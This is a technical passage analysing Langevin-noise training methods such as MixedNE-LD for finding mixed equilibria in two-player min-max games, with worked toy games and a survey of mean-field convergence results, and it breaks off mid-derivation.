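Estimating the gradient from a random batch of data adds its own noise. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed how to limit its effect. They wanted to sample the parameters of statistical models in proportion to their probability given the data, without processing the whole dataset at every step. If the estimated gradient has variance V and the step size is η, batch noise contributes η²V to the variance of a step and the injected noise contributes 2ηε², so the batch noise becomes negligible relative to the injected noise as η shrinks. Welling and Teh therefore let the step size fall to zero, slowly enough that the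 step sizes still sum to infinity, and note that this slows exploration.

With a fixed step size η, batch noise raises the effective temperature to about ε² + ηV/2, where V is the variance of the estimated gradient. For their synthetic data, Hsieh and colleagues started with η = 0.01 and ε = 0.01. At those settings, the injected noise and the batch noise contribute equally if the gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the standard deviation is larger, most of the spread comes from the batches, and lowering ε does little to narrow the distribution.

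Hsieh and colleagues combined Langevin sampling with mirror descent. Their algorithm draws samples from p₁ and q₁, uses them to estimate the average payoffs that define p₂ and q₂, and runs Langevin updates to sample from p₂ and q₂. It stores the samples from every round and uses all of them to define the next pair. At the end, it picks one round at random and outputs that round's samples, which amounts to sampling from the averages p̄ and q̄.

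### The equilibrium at a fixed temperature

Mirror descent concentrates its distributions as payoffs accumulate. Against the average of the past adversaries, pₜ has the temperature 1/(η(t − 1)), which falls towards zero. If both players instead keep the temperature at τ and respond only to each other's current distributions, a balance between them has to satisfy

p(θ) ∝ exp(J(θ, q)/τ),
q(ω) ∝ exp(−J(p, ω)/τ).

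These two equations define the entropy-regularised equilibrium. They are coupled because the formula for p contains q and vice versa.

The name comes from an equivalent description. Let H(p) = −∫ p log p be the entropy of p, which is larger when p is more spread out, and let the protagonist maximise and the adversary minimise

J(p, q) + τH(p) − τH(q).

At the protagonist's best reply, moving a little probability from one θ to another must not change the objective. Therefore J(θ, q) − τ log p(θ) is the same for every θ, which gives the equation for p. The equation for q follows in the same way. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) identifies this solution as the quantal response equilibrium from game theory, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995.

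In the squared-reward game, the equilibrium is p(a) ∝ exp(0.81a²/τ), which belongs to the family of distributions that mirror descent passes through. It guarantees a reward of 0.70 at τ = 0.1 and 0.80 at τ = 0.01.

Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, proved that the coupled equations have exactly one solution if the payoff is smooth and each parameter set is bounded and has no edges, like the surface of a sphere. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) relies on the same uniqueness result. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also worked out how low the temperature must be. Neither player can gain more than s by deviating if

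1/τ ≥ (4/s) log(2 · (1 − V)/V · (2K/s − 1)).

K is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and V here is the share of the parameter set in a ball whose radius is proportional to s. Apart from the logarithm, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to τ. But V shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters, so the required temperature falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number. With 5,000 parameters and a ball whose diameter is 1 per cent of the width of the set, the condition for s = 0.1 requires a temperature of about one millionth. This condition is sufficient, but the squared-reward game gets close to its value at a much higher temperature.

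There may be no solution when network weights are unbounded, as they usually are. If every payoff lies between −M and M, exp(J/τ) is at least exp(−M/τ) everywhere, so its integral over an unbounded space is infinite. Noise then makes the weights drift ever further out instead of sampling a fixed distribution. A bound or a penalty on large weights would prevent this, but the version of MixedNE-LD for robots specifies neither.

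### The shortcuts in MixedNE-LD

Keeping all the samples takes a lot of computation, because every gradient in round t uses the samples from all t rounds so far. The total computation over T rounds therefore grows with T². Over 1,000 rounds with 10 stored samples each, a single Langevin step per round would need about 5 million evaluations of stored opponents. To avoid this, Hsieh and colleagues dropped the samples from earlier rounds and summarised each current distribution by its mean. They call this a "mean-approximation sampling scheme" in the ICML version of their paper.

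MixedNE-LD applies this simplified algorithm to the payoff of a control task. Each round starts with one parameter vector per player, θₜ and ωₜ, and proceeds as follows.

1. Make a working copy θ′ and a running average θ̄ of the protagonist's parameters, both equal to θₜ. Do the same for the adversary with ω′ and ω̄.
2. Move the protagonist's working copy up the payoff against the frozen adversary and add noise: θ′ ← θ′ + η∇J(θ′, ωₜ) + √(2η) ε ξ.
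3. Move the adversary's working copy down the payoff against the frozen protagonist, with independent noise: ω′ ← ω′ − η∇J(θₜ, ω′) + √(2η) ε ξ′.
4. Update the running averages: θ̄ ← (1 − β)θ̄ + βθ′, and likewise for ω̄.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run K times.
6. Start the next round from θₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)θₜ + βθ̄, and likewise for ωₜ₊₁.

Step 2 uses the gradient with respect to θ, and step 3 uses the gradient with respect to ω. After the last round, the algorithm returns one θ and one ω.

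If K were large, the protagonist's working copy would sample from exp(J(θ, ωₜ)/ε²), a blurred best reply to a single adversary, whereas in mirror descent the protagonist replies to the whole history. Play can still converge when players don't reply to the history. *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (2023) proves that it does so in continuous time if each player's distribution moves gradually towards its blurred best reply to the opponent's current distribution. That result applies to two complete distributions, but MixedNE-LD keeps only one point for each. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that Hsieh and colleagues did not analyse the practical version theoretically, and that its nested loops make it hard to analyse.

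The running average is also closer to the newest sample than the derivation suggests. Both papers set β = 0.9, so after step 4 the newest sample has a weight of 90 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, and all earlier ones together 1 per cent. Even if successive samples were independent, θ̄ would have 82 per cent of the variance of a single sample.

At K = 1, where the robot experiments begin, the six steps collapse into

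θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + β²[η∇J(θₜ, ωₜ) + √(2η) ε ξ],

with β² = 0.81. This is gradient ascent-descent with added noise. The averaging merely reduces the step size by 19 per cent and, because it shrinks the noise by the same factor, lowers the temperature from ε² to 0.81ε². What remains of the search for a mixed equilibrium is the noise itself.

### MixedNE-LD inside an actor-critic method

In a control task, the algorithm must also learn the gradient of J. Kamalaruban and colleagues built MixedNE-LD into deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains an actor network that chooses actions together with a critic network Q(s, u) that estimates the return from executing action u in state s. The two-player version has a protagonist actor, an adversary actor and one critic, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and trains them in the noisy-action game.

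At every time step, both actors propose an action and the algorithm adds random exploration noise to each. The robot executes a blend of the two noisy actions. The algorithm stores the state, the blended action, the reward and the next state in a memory of past experience.

For each update, the algorithm draws 128 of these records at random. It first adjusts the critic so that Q(s, u) comes closer to the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, where slowly changing copies of the actors choose the next action. It then uses the critic to compute the actors' gradients. For the protagonist, it calculates how a change in θ would alter the protagonist's action, multiplies this by how a change in the blended action would alter Q, and averages over the records. The protagonist's gradient has a factor of 1 − δ and the adversary's has a factor of δ, because each player controls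 only that share of the action. Steps 2 and 3 of MixedNE-LD then use both gradients.

The theory of Langevin sampling assumes unbiased estimates of the gradient of a fixed function. Here the estimates can be biased, because the states come partly from older policies and the critic is only approximately right. The estimated payoff also changes during the inner loop, even though the opponent is frozen, because the critic changes after every step.

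The gradients of different weights can differ greatly in size, so the algorithm also rescales each step with RMSProp, a common optimiser. For every weight, it keeps a running average of the squared gradient and takes the square root, C, as the gradient's typical recent size. It divides the gradient by C but the noise only by the square root of C:

θ′ ← θ′ + ηC⁻¹∇J + √(2η) ε C^(−1/2) ξ.

The powers differ so that scaling by a constant C leaves the distribution unchanged. The flow of probability is then C⁻¹(ρ∇J − ε²∇ρ), which is zero for the same density as before, ρ ∝ exp(J/ε²). The scaling changes how fast the weights explore this distribution. When C varies with the weights, exact sampling generally needs a further correction term, which the algorithm omits.

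The scaling gives relatively more noise to weights with small gradients. With η = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, which are in the range Kamalaruban and colleagues used, a weight whose gradient is typically about 1 moves by 0.0001 per step, with noise of 0.000014. If the gradient is typically about 0.01, the scaled step is still 0.0001, but the noise is 0.00014, which is larger than the step. The adversary's gradients carry the factor δ, so at δ = 0.1 they tend to be smaller than the protagonist's. If the two sets of gradients are otherwise alike, the adversary gets about three times as much noise per step as the protagonist.

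Langevin noise changes the network's weights and therefore its behaviour in every state, whereas DDPG's exploration noise changes only the action taken at one moment. Kamalaruban and colleagues used both during training and switched off exploration noise when they evaluated the policies.

### What the mean leaves out

MixedNE-LD uses the mean both as a stand-in for the opponent during training and as the finished policy. The squared-reward game shows how these uses differ. In that game, the mean works well as a stand-in because the players' actions interact only through the term 0.18ab, so each player's gradient depends on the opponent's action distribution only through its mean.

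The mean fails completely as a final policy. The optimal mixture plays +1 and −1 with equal probability, so its mean is the action 0, which guarantees a reward of 0 instead of 0.81. An algorithm that sampled the distribution perfectly and then returned its mean would do worse than the pure strategy of always playing +1.

In practice the algorithm might never reach that mean. To get from +1 to −1, the action has to pass through 0, where the density is lower by a factor of exp(0.81/τ), or about 3,300 at τ = 0.1 and 10³⁵ at τ = 0.01. At the higher temperature, a sufficiently long average would cover both sides and end up near 0. At the lower one, the samples would stay on the side where they started, and the finished policy would play close to +1 or −1. Neither outcome gives the protagonist the benefit of mixing, and the second guarantees at most 0.64, the reward of the best deterministic policy.

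The mean can also represent the opponent poorly if the payoff is not linear in the opponent's parameters. Suppose an adversary's only parameter is the sideways force it applies to a walking robot, and it pushes hard to the left or hard to the right with equal probability. The mean adversary does not push at all, so a robot that trains against it does not learn to stay upright when pushed.

Averaging the weights of a network raises a further problem, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, suppose a small network turns the state s into the action v tanh(ws). The weights v = w = 1 and v = w = −1 define exactly the same policy, but their mean defines a policy that always outputs 0. Averaging can therefore produce a different policy even when all the samples define the same one. Welling and Teh avoid this problem by estimating a quantity that depends on the parameters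 separately for every sample and averaging the results, instead of calculating it once at the average parameters.

Hsieh and colleagues defend using the mean on practical grounds. It avoids the growing archive of samples, and they describe the resulting updates as requiring as little computation as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. They also argue that the mean makes training more stable and is often easier to obtain than the samples themselves. They point to earlier success with Entropy-SGD, which trains a single network by averaging Langevin samples of its weights.

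The success of Entropy-SGD is a fair argument for averaging samples that lie close together. Its penalty keeps the samples near the current weights, where the average of several good networks is likely to be good too. But in a game where mixing helps, the good policies have to behave differently from one another. The more a task needs a mixed strategy, the weaker the evidence from Entropy-SGD for replacing that strategy with its mean.

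The experiments of Hsieh and colleagues support the simplified algorithm as a way of training GANs. After 100,000 iterations on a synthetic task with 25 clusters of points, it reproduced the clusters' positions and spread more accurately than Adam, a widely used optimiser. On photographs of bedrooms, Adam's output eventually degenerated into noise, while the simplified algorithm still produced recognisable images. On handwritten digits, all the methods did about equally well. The researchers judged the results by eye because they distrusted the available numerical scores. They compared the simplified algorithm only with ordinary optimisers, not with the version that keeps all its samples, so the experiments do not measure what is lost by keeping only the mean.

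Kamalaruban and colleagues write that sampling is meant to give a "stabler training algorithm" and leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one. Their algorithm outputs a single deterministic network, the last θ. This is a pure strategy, so an adversary can learn to predict it. To deploy a mixture, a user would have to store many samples of θ and draw one at the start of each episode.

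## What does the noise do in games with only two parameters?

Kamalaruban and colleagues make their case for noise with a game small enough to check by hand. Each player has a single parameter between −2 and 2, and the payoff is

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω.

The protagonist chooses θ to raise f and the adversary chooses ω to lower it. Noiseless training can stop at bad points in this game, and MixedNE-LD escapes them. But the escape depends on both the noise and the algorithm's inner loop, and it does not lead to an equilibrium.

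### A curve of bad stationary points

The two slopes of the payoff are

∂f/∂θ = ω(2θω − 1) and ∂f/∂ω = θ(2θω − 1).

Both gradients are zero at (0, 0) and everywhere on the curve θω = 0.5. At (0, 0) the payoff is 0, and neither player can change it alone because θω stays at zero. This point is therefore a pure equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0. On the curve the payoff is −0.25, the lowest possible, and the protagonist would gain by moving θ in either direction.

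Theorem 1 compares MixedNE-LD with gradient ascent-descent and with extra-gradient, the trial-step method introduced earlier as extrapolation. With infinitely small steps, the two noiseless methods follow the same path, and from any start with θω > 0.5 that path ends on the curve. Noisy updates that start on the curve lower θω on average. After two of them,

E[θ₃ω₃] = θ₁ω₁ − 4η²(η(θ₁² + ω₁²) + 14η²).

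Theorem 2 asks whether better step sizes would rescue the noiseless methods. It divides each player's slope by the exact second derivative of the payoff, as Newton's method does, which gives

dθ/dt = (2θω − 1)/(2ω) and dω/dt = −(2θω − 1)/(2θ).

The product θω changes at the rate ω dθ/dt + θ dω/dt. The two terms cancel, so θω stays constant, and Newton steps that start with a non-zero product can never reach (0, 0). These steps get stuck on the curve only if they start there. From θ = ω = 1, for example, θ grows and ω shrinks until θ reaches the edge of its range.

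Kamalaruban and colleagues present Theorem 2 as evidence about adaptive optimisers, but Adam and RMSProp divide by the recent size of the gradient, not by the second derivative. The theorem also does not rule out other uses of second derivatives. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) presents a second-order method that provably escapes cycles and converges to a local min-max equilibrium from a suitable starting point.

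In the simulations, MixedNE-LD used a step size of 0.1, a noise level ε of 0.01, 50 inner steps and β = 0.5. When started far from (0, 0), ascent-descent and extra-gradient stopped on the curve, while MixedNE-LD stayed near it for a few iterations and then left. When started close to (0, 0), extra-gradient tended to do better than ascent-descent. Kamalaruban and colleagues found the same pattern with the sign of the payoff reversed, where the adversary is at the worst point of its own payoff.

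### Where training goes without noise

Under ascent-descent with infinitely small steps, θ² + ω² changes at the rate

2θ · ω(2θω − 1) − 2ω · θ(2θω − 1) = 0.

The players therefore stay on a circle around (0, 0). The same cancellation occurs in every game whose payoff depends only on the product of the two parameters. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, had already proved it for a GAN with one parameter per network, and *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) repeats the proof for a newer training objective. Kamalaruban and colleagues nevertheless write that the continuous-time dynamics either get trapped or converge to the equilibrium, but the dynamics can converge only if training starts at (0, 0).

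The outcome depends on the radius r of the circle. The angle φ of the point (θ, ω) changes at the rate 1 − r² sin 2φ. For r below 1 this rate is always positive, so the players circle forever. About a fifth of the points in the square of permitted parameters lie in this region. For r above 1 the circle crosses the curve, and the players stop at a crossing unless they reach the edge of the square first. This includes starts that Theorem 1 does not mention. For example, from θ = 1.2 and ω = 0, where the product is zero, training ends near θ = 1.11 and ω = 0.45. The game is a simple case of a result in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019), which showed for a wide class of games that, from a substantial share of starts, ascent-descent can converge to points that are not min-max solutions.

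Only half of the curve attracts the players. The product changes at the rate

d(θω)/dt = (ω² − θ²)(2θω − 1),

so a small deviation from 0.5 shrinks where |θ| > |ω| and grows where |θ| < |ω|. On the attracting half, the protagonist does start to climb away from its worst point, but the adversary adjusts ω faster and restores the product to 0.5. On the other half, a small push sends the players round the circle to the attracting half.

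With finite steps, the two noiseless methods behave differently, which the continuous-time theorem cannot capture. Ascent-descent multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 + η²(2θω − 1)², so it spirals outwards even when it starts near the equilibrium, and it can then get stuck on the curve. Near (0, 0) the payoff is almost −θω, so extra-gradient spirals inwards, as it does in the xy game.

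Changing the players' relative learning rates also changes the size of the trap, even without noise. If the protagonist learns m times as fast as the adversary, the curve attracts only where θ² > mω². At m = 64, no part of the curve strictly inside the square attracts. Making the adversary faster instead enlarges the trap. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) studies unequal learning rates in general and warns that training can still end in a cycle.

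### How the inner loop carries the protagonist away

MixedNE-LD freezes the opponent during its inner loop, so the adversary can no longer respond while the protagonist climbs. Take the point θ = ω = 0.707, which lies on the curve. With ω frozen, the payoff is a parabola in θ with its minimum at 0.707, and the protagonist sits at the bottom. Each inner step multiplies its distance from 0.707 by

1 + 2ηω² = 1.1.

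While θ is frozen, each step moves the adversary's working copy closer to the minimum of its loss, multiplying the remaining distance by 0.9.

At the simulated settings, a single noisy update moves each parameter by about 0.0045. The protagonist's deviations compound over 50 inner steps. If the edges of the square did not limit them, their standard deviation would reach 1.1, while the adversary's would stay near 0.01. Averaging carries a little under half of the protagonist's movement into the next round, which is enough to take it well away from the curve.

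The noise is needed only to move θ off the exact minimum. Without noise, a protagonist whose θ began 0.01 away from 0.707 would be 1.2 away after 50 steps. The simulated comparison between MixedNE-LD and ordinary ascent-descent, which has no inner loop, therefore varied both the noise and the inner loop.

With a single inner step, the setting the robot experiments start with, MixedNE-LD is ascent-descent with noise. Small noise does not get the players away from the attracting half of the curve. At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, for example, a deviation of θω from 0.5 decays at the rate 1.5. If ε is 0.01 and the steps are small, this pull keeps θω within about 0.01 of 0.5 most of the time, despite the noise. The parameters can drift along the curve, but the protagonist's payoff stays close to −0.25.

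### What the average over two steps measures

The noisy half of Theorem 1 concerns simultaneous updates with ε = 1, without the inner loop or the averaging. Write s for θω and g for 2s − 1. One gradient step changes the product to

s + ηg(ω² − θ²) − η²g²s.

On the curve g is zero, so the first update adds only noise, with variance 2η, to each parameter. This leaves the average of s at 0.5. The second update then contributes two terms. The average of g(ω² − θ²) is zero, because 2s(ω² − θ²) and ω² − θ² both average ω₁² − θ₁². The average of g²s is

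4η(θ₁² + ω₁²) + 56η².

Multiplying this by −η² gives exactly the reduction in Theorem 1, so the formula is correct.

But the reduction is tiny. With η = 0.01 and θ₁² + ω₁² = 1, two updates lower θω by 0.0000046 on average, while the first update alone gives θω a standard deviation of 0.14. The reduction is also the same size on both halves of the curve, although one half attracts and the other repels. It comes from the finite length of the gradient step, not from the instability that lets the protagonist escape.

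The average squared distance from (0, 0) rises, although Kamalaruban and colleagues describe the result as a decrease in "the distance to NE in expectation". The product can shrink while the distance grows, since the product is also zero at points such as (2, 0). Each injection of noise adds 4η to the squared distance, θ² + ω², on average, and the gradient step never reduces it. After two updates at η = 0.01, the average squared distance has grown from 1 to at least 1.08.

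### The game has more than one mixed equilibrium

Kamalaruban and colleagues also state that (0, 0) is both the pure and the mixed equilibrium. It is the only pure one, but not the only mixed one. If the protagonist draws θ from any distribution with mean zero, its average payoff against a given ω is

E[θ²]ω² − E[θ]ω = E[θ²]ω²,

which the adversary minimises by playing ω = 0. Against ω = 0, every θ earns 0, so the protagonist has no reason to change either. Tossing a coin between +2 and −2 is therefore as much an equilibrium strategy as always playing 0.

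A perfect sampler would not settle at (0, 0). In the entropy-regularised equilibrium at a low temperature τ, the adversary's distribution is a narrow bell curve around 0 with variance τ/(2m), where m is the average of θ². In the protagonist's equation τ then cancels, which leaves

p(θ) ∝ exp(θ²/(2m)).

Solving for m on the interval from −2 to 2 gives about 1.77. The density of θ is three times as high at the ends of the interval as at the centre, no matter how low the temperature is. If θ converged to 0, that would suggest the algorithm was not sampling this equilibrium.

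With the simulated settings, MixedNE-LD cannot settle at (0, 0) in any case. Near that point, 50 inner steps against a frozen opponent move the protagonist's copy by about −5ω and the adversary's by about 5θ. After averaging, θ has changed by −2.45ω and ω by 2.45θ, so each round multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by about 2.6 until the parameters are no longer small.

Leaving the curve does not by itself make the final policy more robust either. Against any single θ of magnitude 0.25 or more, the adversary can play ω = 1/(2θ) and hold the payoff to −0.25, which is what the protagonist earned on the curve. A run that left the curve and ended at θ = 1.5 would guarantee no more than one that stayed at θ = 0.707. A mixture with mean zero guarantees 0, but so does playing θ = 0 every time, so this game does not require a mixed strategy.

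The two-parameter game shows that training can stop at a point where one player is doing as badly as possible, and that noise with a long enough inner loop can restart it. This fits the aim of Kamalaruban and colleagues, who study the advantages of MixedNE-LD as a training algorithm and do not set out to defend the mixed equilibrium as a better solution. The game does not show whether the same thing happens with neural networks. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers considered the example marginal to robust control, and another found it too stylised. The meta-review records continued disagreement over whether the effect in the game also explains the results on robots.

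### Wandering among equally good equilibria

In a second game, f = θ²ω², noiseless training reaches an equilibrium from almost any start. Every pair (θ, 0) is an equilibrium, because ω = 0 makes the payoff 0 whatever θ is, and the payoff can never be lower. The points (0, ω) with ω ≠ 0 are also stationary, but they minimize the protagonist's payoff. Training that starts elsewhere does not converge to them, because any nonzero θ grows in magnitude. Noiseless ascent-descent again conserves θ² + ω², but here it moves along the circle until ω reaches 0. From θ = 0.8 and ω = 0.6, it ends at θ = 1 and ω = 0.

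When noise pushes ω away from 0, the slope 2θ²ω pulls it back. The protagonist's slope, 2θω², is almost zero when ω is near 0, so θ drifts at random along the line of equilibria. With the first game's settings, the noise moves θ by about 0.016 in each round, which adds up to about 0.2 after 200 rounds.

The first version of the paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues presented this wandering as an advantage, because exploration is useful in reinforcement learning. A reviewer pointed out that reinforcement learning mainly needs exploration of the task's states, not of the parameters, and the later version drops the claim. In this game the wandering has no effect on robustness, since every θ guarantees the same payoff.

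### Traps that also hold noisy methods

In some games, training can get stuck despite moderate noise. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) prove in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that methods with noisy gradients and shrinking steps avoid unstable points and cycles, but converge with high probability to attracting ones if they start nearby. Their analysis excludes algorithms that sample mixed strategies. Langevin noise is also stronger than the noise they study, because it shrinks only with the square root of the step size. At a fixed temperature, it can eventually push training out of an attractor, though this may take exponentially longer as the temperature falls.

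One of their examples has a stationary point that attracts training from nearby, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels anything that approaches from outside. In the notation used here, the payoff is

ω(θ − 0.45) + h(ω) − h(θ), with h(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6,

and the point is near θ = 0.4, ω = 0.08. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher call it a desirable solution that existing algorithms are very unlikely to find. Yet the second derivative of the payoff in θ is about +0.33 there, so the protagonist is again at a local minimum of its own payoff, just as on the curve θω = 0.5. Missing this point is therefore no great loss.

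Their other example adds a small term to the xy game:

f(θ, ω) = θω + c(θ²/2 − θ⁴/4),

where c is a small positive number and both parameters can take any value. Under ascent-descent, θ² + ω² now changes at the rate 2c(θ² − θ⁴). Over one turn of a circle of radius r, θ² averages r²/2 and θ⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. These are equal at r² = 4/3, so smaller circles grow and larger ones shrink until training settles into a cycle at a radius of about 1.15. Extra-gradient ends up there as well once its steps are small enough, although it solves the unmodified xy game.

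Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher class this cycle as spurious because it contains no stationary point, but it is quite a good result for a protagonist that may use a mixed strategy. The game has no pure equilibrium, and the best single choice, θ = 0, guarantees a payoff of 0. The mixed equilibrium, in which θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and ω is 0, has a value of c/4. If the protagonist draws θ at random from the positions it passes through on the cycle, θ averages zero, so the adversary cannot exploit it, and the guaranteed payoff is close to c/6, two thirds of the value of the game. A protagonist that keeps only its last θ, as MixedNE-LD does, has no such guarantee, because an adversary that knows a non-zero θ can lower the payoff without limit.

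## Do noisy training dynamics converge to a mixed equilibrium?

Noisy training does not always converge to a mixed equilibrium, even in an idealised model that gives each player an infinite population of copies. *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) constructs a game in which two such populations cycle forever without converging. Existing convergence proofs rely on slowing one player down, changing what the players respond to, assuming strong noise and weak coupling, or starting training close to the equilibrium.

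### A population of noisy copies

MixedNE-LD keeps one θ and one ω. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues studied a model that is easier to analyse, in which each player has n copies of its parameters. Every copy follows the gradient of its average payoff against all n copies of the opponent, and every copy receives its own Langevin noise:

dθᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇J(θᵢ, ωⱼ) dt + √(2τ) dBᵢ,
dωᵢ = −(1/n) Σⱼ ∇J(θⱼ, ωᵢ) dt + √(2τ) dB′ᵢ.

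The first gradient is with respect to θᵢ and the second with respect to ωᵢ. The terms dBᵢ and dB′ᵢ are independent Gaussian noise, which adds variance 2τ dt to each parameter over a short time dt. Copies of the same player affect each other only through the opponent.

As n grows, the two populations approach densities p and q that follow a pair of deterministic equations, called mean-field Langevin descent-ascent:

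∂p/∂t = −∇·(p∇J(θ, q)) + τ∇²p,
∂q/∂t = ∇·(q∇J(p, ω)) + τ∇²q.

Suppose p and q stop changing. Each population then faces a fixed opponent, so its Langevin dynamics have only one stationary distribution, the blurred best reply. The two populations must therefore be blurred best replies to each other, which happens only at the entropy-regularised equilibrium.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved this much, but they did not prove that the populations converge. The convergence results available to them required a temperature comparable to the steepest slope of the payoff, which is too high to approximate the original game's equilibrium closely.

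Two populations are harder to analyse than one because their shared objective can go up and down. A single population that climbs a fixed payoff always increases its average payoff plus τ times its entropy. With two players, J(p, q) + τH(p) − τH(q) changes at the rate

∫ p |∇(J(θ, q) − τ log p)|² dθ − ∫ q |∇(J(p, ω) + τ log q)|² dω.

The first term is the protagonist's progress and the second is the adversary's. Their difference can have either sign, so proving convergence requires another quantity that keeps shrinking.

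### Letting one player move faster

*Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (Lu, 2022) identifies a quantity that shrinks during training when the two populations move at very different speeds. The fast population stays close to its blurred best reply, so the slow one in effect improves its own worst case, which is a single-player optimization problem. Ma and Ying had already proved convergence when one population is infinitely faster. Lu extended this to finite speed ratios by adding the slow population's shortfall from the equilibrium value to a multiple of the fast population's distance from its blurred best reply. This sum shrinks exponentially if the speed ratio is large enough.

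The theorem requires a smooth payoff and a bounded parameter space without edges, such as a torus, where every parameter wraps around like an angle. The payoff need not be concave or convex, and either player may be the fast one.

The difficulty is the size of the ratio. Let M be the largest absolute payoff, and let K bound how strongly one player's parameters affect the other's gradient. At low temperatures, and ignoring constants, the theorem asks for a ratio of

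(K/τ)² exp(M/τ).

With M = K = 1, that is about 2 million at τ = 0.1 and 10⁴⁷ at τ = 0.01. The guaranteed rate of convergence also falls, roughly in proportion to τ exp(−M/τ).

An algorithm with finite steps could not use such extreme speed ratios, because the fast player's step must stay small enough for stability and the slow player's step must be smaller still by a factor equal to the ratio. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, make this point and recommend comparable speeds. They also prove convergence for any fixed ratio, including equal speeds, but under much stricter conditions on the game. The payoff must be strongly concave in θ and strongly convex in ω over distances greater than some R. At shorter distances it may curve the wrong way by up to m, if mR² is at most 2πτ. The players must also influence each other only weakly. The theorem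 sets two limits on this influence, and their product does not depend on the speed ratio, so an extreme ratio does not extend the theorem to more strongly coupled games.

### Responding to past opponents

Lu and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, keep the two populations' speeds equal and change what each population responds to. They build on Kim and colleagues (2024), who had each population follow a weighted average of its gradients against all the opponent's past distributions and proved that the error shrinks polynomially with time. Lu and Monmarché make the weights decay exponentially, so that a distribution from s time units ago is weighted in proportion to exp(−as). If a is small enough, the populations converge exponentially fast to the entropy-regularised equilibrium from any initial distributions with finite entropy.

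A long memory makes the opponent appear to change slowly, which gives each population time to settle into its reply. The memory length required by the theorem's condition increases sharply as the temperature τ falls. For payoffs between −1 and 1 with mixed second derivatives of at most 1, the required memory 1/a is about 2 time units at τ = 1 and about a trillion at τ = 0.1. A shorter memory may work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

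Lu's paper and the later one with Monmarché also treat cooling, in which the temperature falls towards zero during training. (The Lu of both papers is Yulong Lu; An's co-author is Jianfeng Lu.) If τ falls in proportion to 1/log t, and the speed ratio or the memory changes at a suitable rate, the populations approach a mixed equilibrium of the original game. The Nikaidô–Isoda error, the total that both players could gain by deviating, is at most a constant times

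log log t / log t.

This expression is 0.19 at t = 10⁶ and 0.12 at t = 10¹², so training a million times longer improves the guarantee by little more than a third.

### Starting near the equilibrium

In February 2026, two groups independently proved local convergence for the original dynamics, with both players updating at the same speed and no averaging. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Wang and Chizat, 2026) and *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* both show that populations starting close enough to the entropy-regularised equilibrium approach it exponentially fast. Neither result needs a concave-convex payoff.

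Near the equilibrium, the players affect each other with opposite signs, so their interaction can rotate the pair around the equilibrium, as in the xy game, but cannot push it outwards. Gradient and noise together pull each population back towards its stationary distribution. Wang and Chizat prove that, near the equilibrium, the pair converges at least as fast as the slower player would with its opponent fixed at equilibrium. This can still be very slow at low temperatures. In the squared-reward game, the barrier between the two good actions makes the settling time grow roughly like exp(0.81/τ).

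The two papers measure closeness differently, which matters for finite populations. Wang and Chizat use the χ² divergence, which is infinite for any finite set of points. The other paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. It can therefore treat a population of N copies directly. Older bounds on the gap between N copies and an infinite population grew exponentially with time, so they were informative only up to times of order log N. The new theorem covers times up to an exponential in N. Starting near the equilibrium, the expected distance from it is at most

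C exp(−λt) × (initial distance) + C′N^(−κ),

where λ and κ do not depend on N.

The second term is an error that further training does not remove, and in high dimensions it shrinks very slowly as copies are added. Even with perfect sampling, the typical Wasserstein distance between a smooth distribution in d dimensions and N independent draws from it is of order N^(−1/d) if d is greater than 4. With 5,000 weights, halving this distance would take 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as many copies. The average payoff against any given opponent is much easier to estimate, because the error from N independent draws falls in proportion to 1/√N.

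### A game in which the populations never settle

Wang and Chizat had posed the convergence of the equal-speed dynamics as an open problem in 2024. There was some reason for optimism, because noise ensures that each population settles when its opponent is frozen. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien showed that this is not enough. In the notation used here, their game has the payoff

J(θ, ω) = αθω − ω²/2 + ω⁴/12 + θ²/2 − θ⁴/12,

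where α sets the strength of the coupling and both parameters can be any real number. It resembles the game with a spurious cycle at the end of the previous section, but now both players have a preference for moving away from zero. If the other player's average is zero, the best choices are +√3 and −√3, about 1.73 in magnitude, for either player.

Let m be the average θ in the protagonist's population and n the average ω in the adversary's. Because the coupling term is a simple product, each copy responds only to the opposing average:

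dθ = (αn + θ − θ³/3) dt + √(2τ) dB,
dω = (−αm + ω − ω³/3) dt + √(2τ) dB′.

At the entropy-regularised equilibrium, the population averages m and n are both zero, so neither population can exploit the other's average. At low temperatures, about half of each population is near +√3 and half is near −√3.

Now suppose that there is no noise and all copies of a player start at the same point. The squared distance of the averages from zero, r² = m² + n², changes at the rate

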